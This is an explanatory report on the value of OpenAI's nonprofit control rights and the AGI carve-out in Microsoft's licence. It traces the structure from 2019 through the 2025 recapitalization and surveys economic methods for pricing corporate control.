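# The value of control and of the AGI carve-out to OpenAI's nonprofit

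## The two assets in question and who protects them

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a group of legal entities with a charity at the top. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit corporation founded in 2015 and renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The company is the for-profit arm beneath the nonprofit, and it builds the AI systems and takes in investors' money. It began in 2019 as a limited partnership, later became a limited liability company (LLC), and since 28 October 2025 has been OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of stockholders. The October 2025 change is known as the recapitalization because it replaced an unusual set of profit rights with ordinary stock.

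Until then the nonprofit held two valuable powers that an ownership percentage doesn't measure. It had full authority over the company, and its board could declare that OpenAI had attained artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work. After such a declaration, Microsoft, the company's main commercial partner and a large investor, would have had no right to the new technology. Regulators, critics and OpenAI have argued since late 2024 over what a charity may do with such powers. The argument draws on charity law and corporate finance.

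### The capped-profit arrangement

The company exists because donations fell short. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it wanted to raise the money without giving investors all of the upside. It therefore created what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 in the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect, so some people thought the structure "limited" in name only. Later investors negotiated their own caps. By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

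The nonprofit's above-cap claim was its right to everything past the caps. The claim would pay out only if OpenAI was extremely successful, which OpenAI said it expected to be. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a cap of 10 times their investment, and nobody else had a claim on the profits. If the company paid out $80 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing from the claim; if it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion.

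The arrangement also put the nonprofit in charge. According to *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit was the only member of OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity that served as general partner of the limited partnership and as manager of the LLC in which Microsoft had invested. A general partner runs a partnership, while the limited partners mostly supply the money. The nonprofit could therefore direct the company regardless of its ownership share. Aprill and her co-authors inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit's interest in the LLC was 50 percent or less.

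### Charitable assets and fair market value

A charitable asset is property or a right that an organization holds for a stated purpose rather than for the benefit of owners. The nonprofit's stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors may sell or swap its assets, but not for less than they are worth, and whatever the nonprofit receives in return must still serve that purpose.

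The Markup (2025) reported that a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI in December 2024, citing clauses in its articles of incorporation under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". In a letter to the California attorney general, OpenAI (2025) disputed critics' claim that it had breached what it called a "purported charitable trust".

The word "trust" matters because Delaware holds trustees to a stricter standard than the directors of a charitable corporation. The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) illustrates the difference. In 1985 the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family foundation, had to shed most of its shares in Alleghany, a holding company, or pay a federal tax. It swapped about 1.1 million of them for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby was president of the foundation's board and also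 chaired Alleghany, and all four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, so each had a reason to let the foundation sell cheaply. Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount and the foundation's lawyer wanted a premium, and they settled on market prices. The foundation never hired a banker to assess whether the deal was fair, and Delaware's attorney general challenged it in court.

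The court upheld the swap under corporate law, which allows directors to deal with their own organization for personal gain if the deal is fair. Trust law all but forbids trustees to do the same. The conflicted directors had to prove that the price and their own conduct were fair. The court also held that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The price in the Kirby case was fairly easy to check because both stocks had a market price on the day, but there is no market price for the power to appoint OpenAI's board or to declare AGI.

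The usual standard for such a price is fair market value. Section 5923 of the California Corporations Code defines it as the most likely price in an open and competitive market, with a prudent and well-informed buyer and seller and a reasonable time for offers to come in. That section applies to deals involving nonprofit health facilities, so it does not govern OpenAI, but the idea is general. Federal tax regulations similarly define fair market value as the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree, with neither under pressure to trade and both knowing the relevant facts.

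OpenAI's critics also found a precedent in health care, where many nonprofit providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s. In a petition to the California attorney general about OpenAI, the San Francisco Foundation and other groups noted that the state's regulators had demanded new independent foundations, funded according to a full and fair valuation of the charitable assets. According to the attorney general's guidance, when a large charity converts, the office usually wants independent appraisals or other evidence that the terms are fair to the charity.

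Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups, argued that no sum could replace the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit, because control was how it pursued its purpose.

### The attorneys general

An ordinary company has shareholders who can sue if directors sell its property too cheaply. A charity has beneficiaries instead, and they are often too many or too scattered to act, so state attorneys general act for them. The details vary by state, but every state gives its attorney general authority to protect assets dedicated to charitable purposes, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2021).

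The attorneys general of Delaware and California both have authority over OpenAI. Delaware's has it because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's has it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement with OpenAI of 27 October 2025 (the MOU), cites a state law that covers out-of-state charities doing business in California. The two attorneys general do not have equal power. Aprill and her co-authors thought that only Delaware's had authority over the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as who sits on its board.

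Almost nobody else can step in. Aprill and her co-authors thought that ousted directors might be able to sue, but found it unclear whether any other private party could. The federal tax authorities can require a charity to keep to some valid charitable purpose, but generally do not mind whether it is the one in its founding documents. Protection therefore depends heavily on two state offices. Aprill and her co-authors worried about this too, calling Delaware "remarkably hands-off" and noting regulators' depleted budgets. Delaware's own attorney general had already raised a similar concern in the Kirby case, arguing that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law unambiguously gives the job to that official, and that an attorney general who lets a deal pass in effect ratifies it for the beneficiaries.

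The attorneys general of Delaware and California both let the recapitalization proceed, on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had spent a year on her review and had hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. She treated the nonprofit's control of the company and its financial treatment in the deal as separate concerns. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, but he relied on information that OpenAI had supplied and expressly reserved his rights. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of the company, say in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that his office still had an investigation of OpenAI open in 2026, and that the office confirmed this in answer to their records request.

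### Cash-flow rights and control rights

A founder might own 1 percent of a company's equity but hold all of its votes. If the company is worth $100 billion, the founder's stake is worth $1 billion, and the founder gets one cent of every dollar the company pays to shareholders. This claim on the money is a cash-flow right. The founder also has control rights, which are legal powers to decide what a company does or who runs it. The founder alone chooses the directors, and through them decides what the company sells and whether it accepts a takeover. The other shareholders own 99 percent of the equity but cannot remove anyone, because they have no votes.

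If the founder gives all the votes to the other shareholders for nothing, a table of who owns what does not change, because the founder still owns 1 percent. But the founder has given away control of a $100 billion company.

Buyers pay extra for a stake that gives them control of a company, an amount called the control premium. If a company's shares trade at $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for a block large enough to control it, the premium is $3 a share, or 30 percent.

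The nonprofit's holdings also divide into cash-flow rights and control rights. Before the recapitalization, its above-cap claim was a cash-flow right and its power over the general partner was a control right. Now its financial claim is ordinary stock, and its power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from separate Class N shares. Under the MOU, the nonprofit keeps that power as long as it holds the Class N shares, whatever else it owns. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could therefore sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company at the closing, slightly more than the nonprofit's 26 percent, but the nonprofit appoints all of the directors.

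### The AGI carve-out

The second asset was the AGI carve-out, a contract term that used to exclude AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit's board had the power to decide whether a system met that definition, a decision called the AGI declaration. According to OpenAI's website, as quoted by VentureBeat, such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved "for the Nonprofit to govern".

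Descriptions of the clause differ over how much Microsoft stood to lose. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, writes that Microsoft's existing licences would end when the board made its declaration. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, likewise says Microsoft's rights would become null and void. The narrower wording on OpenAI's website excluded AGI and limited the licence to "pre-AGI technology", which suggests that Microsoft would have kept what it already had and lost only what came next. The difference between these readings is small if AGI is worth far more than everything before it.

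The licence was an agreement between the company and Microsoft, but the nonprofit held the power to declare that AGI had been reached. That power was valuable because it let the nonprofit decide who could use AGI, and because even the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations.

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake leaves out both assets because it measures only a share of the company's stock. The percentage would be the same without the Class N shares or the AGI carve-out in Microsoft's licence. The carve-out could still affect the stock's value, since investors might pay more for a company that can one day shut out its largest licensee. But every stockholder, including Microsoft, would gain as much per share as the nonprofit.

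### Kept, converted or given up

In a restructuring, the nonprofit can keep, convert or give up a right like these. It has kept the right if it can still exercise it, and converted the right if it received something identifiable in exchange, such as shares, cash or a different power. Otherwise, it has given the right up.

The nonprofit's above-cap claim was converted into other assets. The profit caps are gone, so the nonprofit can no longer collect profits above them. In place of its old economic interest, it received stock and a warrant, which gives it a right to further shares if the stock price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The conversion may have been a bad bargain, depending on whether the fair market value of the stock and warrant matched that of the claim.

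Control is harder to classify because it includes several powers, such as appointing directors, blocking a sale and halting the release of an AI system. The nonprofit could keep some of these and lose others, so each has to be classified separately. Under the test, a power counts as kept if the nonprofit can still use it, however little it does. For example, Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report by the campaign behind the open letter, found that the nonprofit still had its power over the company's board, but identified warning signs that it was not overseeing the company independently enough. That power still counts as kept.

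## 2019 to 2023: how the nonprofit acquired control and the power to declare AGI

To sort the nonprofit's rights into those it kept, converted and gave up, we first need a list of what it held at the start. Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which lawyers put many emails, term sheets and contracts from OpenAI's early years on the public record. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, accused its leaders of betraying the charity. In a motion of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk could not enforce a charitable trust, partly because he had not made the cash donations himself, and that there was no such trust to enforce. The judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* let the case go to trial. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon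 Musk* (2026).

### The founders' dispute over control

In 2017 the founders considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and fell out over who would run it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes their emails. One proposed ownership table gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever 11.01 percent each. The founders bargained separately over board seats. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others, which would have made a tie possible. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or more. The talks got as far as incorporating a public benefit corporation in September 2017, eight years before the company took that form.

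Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it, but that they would not accept a structure that gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that they should either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He stopped his quarterly donations and left the board in February 2018. The founders were already treating control as separate from equity, and two of them were more willing to give up their equity than to let one person have control.

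The idea that a charity's board should decide what happens to dangerous technology was older still. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own whatever the laboratory produced, with five people deciding how to use it in unclear cases. That November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

### How the nonprofit ran the company

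On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet for a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI announced in March 2019. The nonprofit's power over the partnership changed in several steps.

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP through OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner that ran it, which the nonprofit owned. Investors and employees were limited partners, who normally take no part in managing a partnership and in return can't lose more than they put in. Nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, because a charity has no shareholders to elect its directors and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors.

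In its announcement, OpenAI used "general partner" to mean the nonprofit itself, although the general partner was actually OpenAI GP LLC. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, since the nonprofit was the LLC's only owner. But a general partner is liable for a partnership's debts, and organizations often give that role to an LLC to protect their other property.

Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, that the board approved an agreement in 2018 under which the nonprofit also contributed assets to the company and received a limited partner interest and a "residual interest". Both are cash-flow rights, and the residual interest appears to be the above-cap claim. The nonprofit's control came from owning the general partner, and the courtroom account includes no price for that control. The nonprofit was setting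 up the company itself and had nobody to buy control from, so it had little reason to value it. Anyone valuing that control in 2025 had no original figure to start from.

### What investors and directors agreed to

The 2018 term sheet opened with a warning in a large purple box. OpenAI told investors that they could lose their whole contribution and advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

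Under the legal terms that followed, the company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit. The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all of its cash in research without owing the limited partners anything. The nonprofit's directors owed their fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) only to the nonprofit.

Removing the directors' duties to investors matters because shareholders usually sue for breach of duty. Delaware law allows a partnership agreement to reduce or remove such duties. If OpenAI's board had delayed a product for safety reasons and cost an investor $1 billion, the investor would have had little basis for a claim against the directors.

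OpenAI's final paperwork kept the same priorities and also began with purple boxes. All investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's obligation to its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. As an extreme example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even for reduced payouts or none, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety.

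Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money and was an early reader of the term sheet, called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to argue that investors weren't focused on their returns. The legal terms don't really address this objection about motives, because investors who sign away the right to sue over lost profits may still expect profits and may have other ways to press for them.

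Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay out profits to investors or employees.

The board had eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, and the others were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. At most three of the eight could hold stakes, which left at least five free to vote on a payout. Altman had told Musk in 2018 that he did not expect to take any equity because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted".

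The rule did not remove every conflict of interest. Hoffman was a director while his charitable foundation was an investor, and it is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether that counted as a stake. The rule also covered only financial stakes in OpenAI, so a director with no shares might still be a close friend of the chief executive or run a business that depended on OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI wrote that it might update this structure as the world changed, and described only its commitment to the mission as permanent.

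### The original control rights

Under this structure the nonprofit had four control rights over the company:

1. Appointing and dismissing. The nonprofit chose who ran the company, including its chief executive, and could remove them without asking investors.
2. Directing operations. Through the general partner, the nonprofit could decide what the company built, released and licensed, whose money it accepted, and whether it merged with anyone.
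3. Putting the mission before profit. The board could delay a product, reinvest all of the company's cash or refuse a payout, and investors had agreed in advance to accept this.
4. Governing AGI. The board could decide that the company had attained AGI, and could then decide who might use it and on what terms.

In practice these powers overlap. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can usually get its way on operations without giving a direct order. The power to put the mission first was also a duty, since the nonprofit's directors had to serve its charitable purpose. The power to govern AGI differed from the rest because it depended partly on Microsoft's licence. The nonprofit could always tell its own company what to do with AGI, but it could keep AGI from Microsoft only if the licence allowed it.

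### The 2019 contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership would focus on AGI, whereas existing AI could learn only specific jobs. OpenAI planned to pay for its computing by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Building a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but it would have changed the company's focus.

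The contract became public as a trial exhibit in May 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short post in The Verge's trial coverage, it is 36 pages long and defines AGI in the same words as OpenAI's former "Our structure" page. Those words come almost unchanged from the Charter, but with "a system" in place of "systems". The singular could matter in a dispute, because a collection of specialized programs that together did most kinds of work might not qualify as AGI.

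The rest of the definition is just as open to argument. "Most economically valuable work" could refer to most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. Suppose that work done on computers accounted for 60 percent of wages but only 40 percent of hours. A system that outperformed people at all of that work, and at nothing else, would be AGI if measured by wages but not if measured by hours. "Outperforms" is unclear too, since a system might do a job slightly worse than a person at a hundredth of the cost. Willison argues generally that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete. Such a loose definition gives whoever applies it a lot of discretion.

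OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that the only risk to this access was a board decision that the AI could outsmart humans. It traces this provision to the original negotiations in 2019. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* likewise describes the board's authority as "sole". Both accounts agree with the "Our structure" page, but they were written after the contract changed, so they are weaker evidence for the exact terms of 2019 than the exhibit is for the definition.

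TechRepublic supports the narrower reading of the clause, under which Microsoft could have kept using existing models after a declaration of AGI but risked losing access to anything OpenAI developed later.

Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy to use in its own products but could still offer the model to customers itself. A licensee with its own copy can build a business on a model without going back to OpenAI for every use. After an AGI declaration, OpenAI would not have had to give Microsoft a copy of its next model.

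Microsoft seems to have given this up for little in return. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If Microsoft had put the chance of a declaration before 2030 at 1 percent, and the loss from one at $50 billion, the expected cost of the clause would have been $500 million. If the chance rose to 20 percent, it would be $10 billion under the same contract.

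### The 2023 amendment and "sufficient AGI"

By 2023 the chance looked much higher. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Microsoft was committing billions more, bringing its total to about $13 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement that year, and Wired described the resulting AGI terms in July 2025.

The board could still declare AGI on its own judgement. If Microsoft disagreed, its only recourse was to go to court, which is slow. Musk, for example, first took his claims against OpenAI to a San Francisco court in February 2024 (Musk 2024, *Complaint*), and a jury in a later federal case reached its verdict more than two years afterwards. AI models go out of date much faster than that, so Microsoft could have won its case and still have lost most of what it was suing to keep, unless a judge had ordered OpenAI to maintain its access in the meantime.

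The amendment added a financial test called sufficient AGI, meaning a system able to generate a set level of profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement that it had passed this test, but Microsoft could not object unreasonably. Such clauses generally require an objection to have some basis in the question being decided. Microsoft could presumably have challenged a profit forecast, but could not have refused merely because it would lose access.

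The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors, reported in December 2024 that the level of profit was about $100 billion (quoted in Willison). This was the most profit that the company's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive in total. The test therefore tied the end of Microsoft's access to the point at which the technology could pay those investors in full. Beyond that point, more of the company's profits would have gone to later investors and, once they too had reached their caps, to the nonprofit.

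The test was based on how much a system could earn, so OpenAI might have claimed to pass it using a forecast, years before earning $100 billion. The test was more concrete than "most economically valuable work" but still left plenty of room for disagreement.

Accounts differ on whether the financial test replaced the board's judgement. The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems with this earning power. If so, the board had lost nearly all its discretion, and Microsoft had gained a partial veto. Wired described two separate tests, and TechRepublic also treated a declaration and the profit threshold as alternatives. This second account fits better with the events of 2025, when the threat of a declaration still gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. If there were two tests, the amendment gave Microsoft a say in the financial one and left the board's original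 power in place.

The amended terms also barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself, though TechRepublic says the bar covered only doing so with OpenAI's research. Without some such term, Microsoft could easily have got around the carve-out. It had a right to OpenAI's technology up to AGI, so it could have taken the last model before a declaration and developed it into an AGI that no OpenAI licence covered. The bar made the board's power to exclude Microsoft worth more, but it also left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's pace and definitions.

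### Whose asset the carve-out was

The limit on Microsoft's licence was the company's asset, but the nonprofit held the power to bring it into effect by declaring AGI. The company owned the technology and granted the licence, so it could keep anything outside the licence, sell it to other customers or offer it to Microsoft at a new price. When deciding whether to declare AGI, the nonprofit's directors had to act in the interests of its mission.

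Under the licence's AGI exclusion, Microsoft would have lost access to technology but kept its capped share of the profits, because it was an investor as well as a licensee. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's nonprofit board sends investors a check for their capped return, says goodbye and goes back to working for humanity.

Any money the nonprofit gained from a declaration of AGI would have reached it through OpenAI's for-profit company. Suppose that Microsoft could make $40 billion a year by selling an AGI system under its licence, and that without the licence the same customers would bring that profit to OpenAI instead. A declaration would have moved the $40 billion to the company. While Microsoft and other investors were still below their caps, some of it would have gone to them. Once they had all reached their caps, all of it would have gone to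 the nonprofit. The carve-out was therefore worth the most money to the nonprofit when combined with its claim to profits above the caps.

The board could also have used the decision to keep AGI off the market altogether, and this non-monetary value belonged only to the nonprofit.

Even so, the nonprofit could rely on the carve-out only because it also controlled the company. The company and Microsoft could rewrite their contract whenever both agreed, as they did in 2023, and the nonprofit could use its control to prevent this. If it had lost that control, the company's managers might have bargained the carve-out away. Whatever Microsoft gave in return would have gone to the company, and would have reached the nonprofit only through its financial interest. But the nonprofit could lose the carve-out and still run the company. An appraiser who valued control and the carve-out separately and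 added the two values would therefore risk counting some of the same power twice.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In May 2023 Musk arranged for his lawyer to review OpenAI's documents to find out what rights Microsoft had. He was concerned that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". That November the nonprofit's board used the strongest of its ordinary powers and fired the CEO, Sam Altman.

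On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Sutskever, one of the directors behind the decision, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The board also removed Brockman from his seat. Brockman testified that he learned of this in an eight-minute call in which nobody gave him a reason, and he resigned from the company shortly afterwards. As the structure's designers had intended, the board did not legally need the consent of investors, who had billions of dollars in the company but no vote.

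By the next morning, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and to buy out those employees' equity stakes. One of OpenAI's co-founders put the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft rather than start a competing company. On the third day, the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for the Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board resigned.

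Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Helen Toner and McCauley, who had helped decide to fire him, lost their board seats, OPB reported. Sutskever also lost his. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

Microsoft appears to have had some influence over the choice of new directors, although it had no right to appoint any. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, a summary of reporting by the technology news site GeekWire, describes texts in which Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives vetted candidates for the board. OpenAI announced Altman's return and the new board later that night. GeekWire cautions that the court filings behind its account are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The messages also don't show how much the Microsoft executives' opinions counted.

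The board had learned that it could dismiss the chief executive but could not make several hundred researchers and engineers work for his replacement. Much of the company's value lay in people who were free to leave, and Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the existing models. Nadella boasted that year that "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything".

The $25 billion estimate is relevant to the price of control because someone who wanted to run a business like OpenAI's could have hired the staff away instead of buying control from the nonprofit. A rational buyer would not pay much more for control than it would cost to rebuild the company elsewhere. The figure is only a rough guide to that cost, since it is one co-founder's estimate for a plan that Microsoft never carried out. The plan would also have left the nonprofit with the company's brand, its customers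 and its rights over any new technology, and Altman's team would have joined a company that had agreed not to build AGI with OpenAI's research.

The old directors backed down in return for Altman coming back without immediately regaining his board seat and accepting an outside investigation into the events around his dismissal. The nonprofit's legal rights did not change. Its new board had the same power to dismiss the chief executive as the old one, under rules that stayed the same until 2025.

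It is hard to know whether an AGI declaration would have met the same resistance as Altman's dismissal. Microsoft would have had even more reason to fight a declaration, but the employees might have sided with the board. The dismissal put the value of their equity in the company at risk, whereas a declaration would have kept the most valuable technology inside that company.

The nonprofit could also block changes more easily than it could direct the company. A board needs the staff's cooperation to run a company, but only a majority vote to reject a sale or a change in its own rights. Employees could put pressure on the board by threatening to leave, but had no authority to give up those rights themselves. When OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control of the company, the decision belonged to the board that had formed around the time Altman returned.

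## December 2024: the plan to give up control, and how control is priced

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company (OpenAI, 2024). The company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the stock and hire its own leaders and staff to run charitable programmes in fields such as health care, education and science.

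OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors would provide that much only in exchange for conventional equity. It also objected that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider investors' interests. OpenAI had deliberately designed the structure that way in 2019, by having directors owe their duties to the nonprofit alone.

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, OpenAI would have to repay that money with 9 percent interest if it did not restructure within two years.

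The plan would have ended the nonprofit's power to choose who ran the company and to direct its operations. The mission would no longer have come before profit, because a PBC's directors must balance the two. The announcement did not mention the power to declare AGI. The nonprofit would presumably have kept votes in proportion to its stake, which press reports put at about a quarter of the company.

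OpenAI promised that the nonprofit's "significant interest" in the company would become shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". It did not say whether that interest included control. Lawyers who spoke to Transformer disagreed over whether the nonprofit had to be paid for control in addition to its share of the company's value. Transformer also reported that valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

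Economists and bankers have four main sources of evidence on what control is worth: the premiums that bidders pay in takeovers, the premiums on large blocks of shares, the price gap between shares with many votes and shares with few, and the payments that controllers receive for giving up their extra votes.

### Premiums in takeovers

A takeover premium compares a bidder's offer with the share price before the bid:

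premium = (offer price − earlier market price) ÷ earlier market price

Takeover premiums commonly fall between 20 and 40 percent. They are easy to collect, because bidders for listed companies have to publish their offers.

A bidder usually pays for more than control. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion on the stock market, and a rival could save $2.5 billion by merging the two firms' offices and factories. If the rival bids $13 billion, the premium is 30 percent, but the savings account for $2.5 billion of the extra $3 billion, leaving at most $500 million as the price of control. Some bidders also think the market has undervalued the target, and some overpay.

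OpenAI's plan did not involve a merger, so there were no savings of this kind to pay for. A takeover premium would therefore tend to overstate the value of the nonprofit's control.

### Premiums on blocks of shares

In 1989 the economists Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced a method that removes most of these savings. They studied private sales of large blocks of shares in listed companies. The buyer of a block gets a share of future profits and influence over the company, while someone who buys a few shares on the exchange after the announcement gets only the share of profits. The difference between the two prices is an estimate of what control is worth to its holder. If the new owner is likely to make the company more profitable, the exchange price should rise too, so the difference mostly excludes that gain.

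To compare companies, the premium has to be scaled by the size of the block:

value of control as a share of equity = block's share of equity × (block price − market price) ÷ market price

*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) illustrates this with a January 1999 sale. The Ofer brothers bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, and the shares traded at 363 shekels on the exchange after the announcement. The brothers paid a 40 percent premium on 53 percent of the equity, so control was worth about 21 percent of the whole company.

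Barclay and Holderness included blocks above 5 percent of the votes, according to Nicodano and Sembenelli (2004), and a block near that threshold may carry little control. Dyck and Zingales chose deals that raised a buyer's stake from below 20 percent of the shares to above 20 percent. They also read news stories about each deal to exclude deals in which control had not changed hands.

Dyck and Zingales's working paper covered 412 deals in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. The published version, *Private benefits of control* (2004), used 393. In both, control was worth 14 percent of a company's equity on average, and country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. The 14 percent average weights each country equally. Weighting each deal equally lowered it to 10 percent in the working paper.

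The average for the United States was only 2 percent across 47 deals, with values ranging from −20 to 40 percent. The value can be negative because a controlling owner has a lot of money tied up in one company and may lose their reputation if it fails.

The premium also depends on how well each side bargains. Dyck and Zingales express this as:

measured value = λB<sub>b</sub> + (1 − λ)B<sub>s</sub> − α(1 − λ)(Y<sub>b</sub> − Y<sub>s</sub>)

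Here λ is the seller's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and α is the block's share of the equity. B is the private benefits of control, meaning value that only the controller gets, and Y is the value of the company to all its shareholders. The subscripts stand for buyer and seller. If the seller has all the bargaining power, λ is 1 and the measured value equals the buyer's private benefits. If the seller has less than that and the company is worth more under the buyer, the last term makes the measured value too low. Dyck and Zingales estimated that sellers captured about two thirds of the gains from a deal. Correcting for this raised their US figure from 1.8 percent, before rounding, to 3.5 percent.

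Later work also suggests a low single-digit percentage. *The determinants of the block premium and of private benefits of control* puts private benefits at 3 percent of a target company's market value. In *International private benefits of control*, Nguyen and Liu (2011) found that these benefits had fallen significantly by 1999–2007.

An average for listed American companies may not suit OpenAI. Dyck and Zingales found lower private benefits of control in countries that protect small shareholders well, enforce their laws and collect their taxes, which all make it harder for a controller to take more than a fair share. OpenAI's investors had signed away much of the usual protection. The nonprofit's control was also complete, whereas the average block in the sample was 38 percent of the shares. Across all countries, a majority block raised the value of control by 9.6 percent of equity. But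 in the American deals alone the effect was small and statistically insignificant, so complete control by itself doesn't justify a much higher figure.

### The price gap between high-vote and low-vote shares

Some companies have two classes of shares that pay similar dividends but carry different numbers of votes. If both classes trade on an exchange, the gap between their prices gives a price for a vote:

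price of a vote = (high-vote share price − low-vote share price) ÷ difference in votes per share

The value of control, as a share of the company, is this figure multiplied by the number of votes needed for control and divided by the company's market value.

Suppose a company has 10 million shares with ten votes each, trading at $11, and 90 million shares with one vote each, trading at $10. The extra $1 buys nine extra votes, so a vote costs about 11 cents. At that price, half of the 190 million votes would cost about $10.6 million, or roughly 1 percent of the company's $1.01 billion market value.

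In *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, Nenova (2003) applied a more refined version to 661 companies in 18 countries in 1997. She adjusted for the chance of a takeover, the cost of holding a large block of shares, and differences in dividends and ease of trading. Control was worth close to half of a company's market value in South Korea and almost nothing in Finland.

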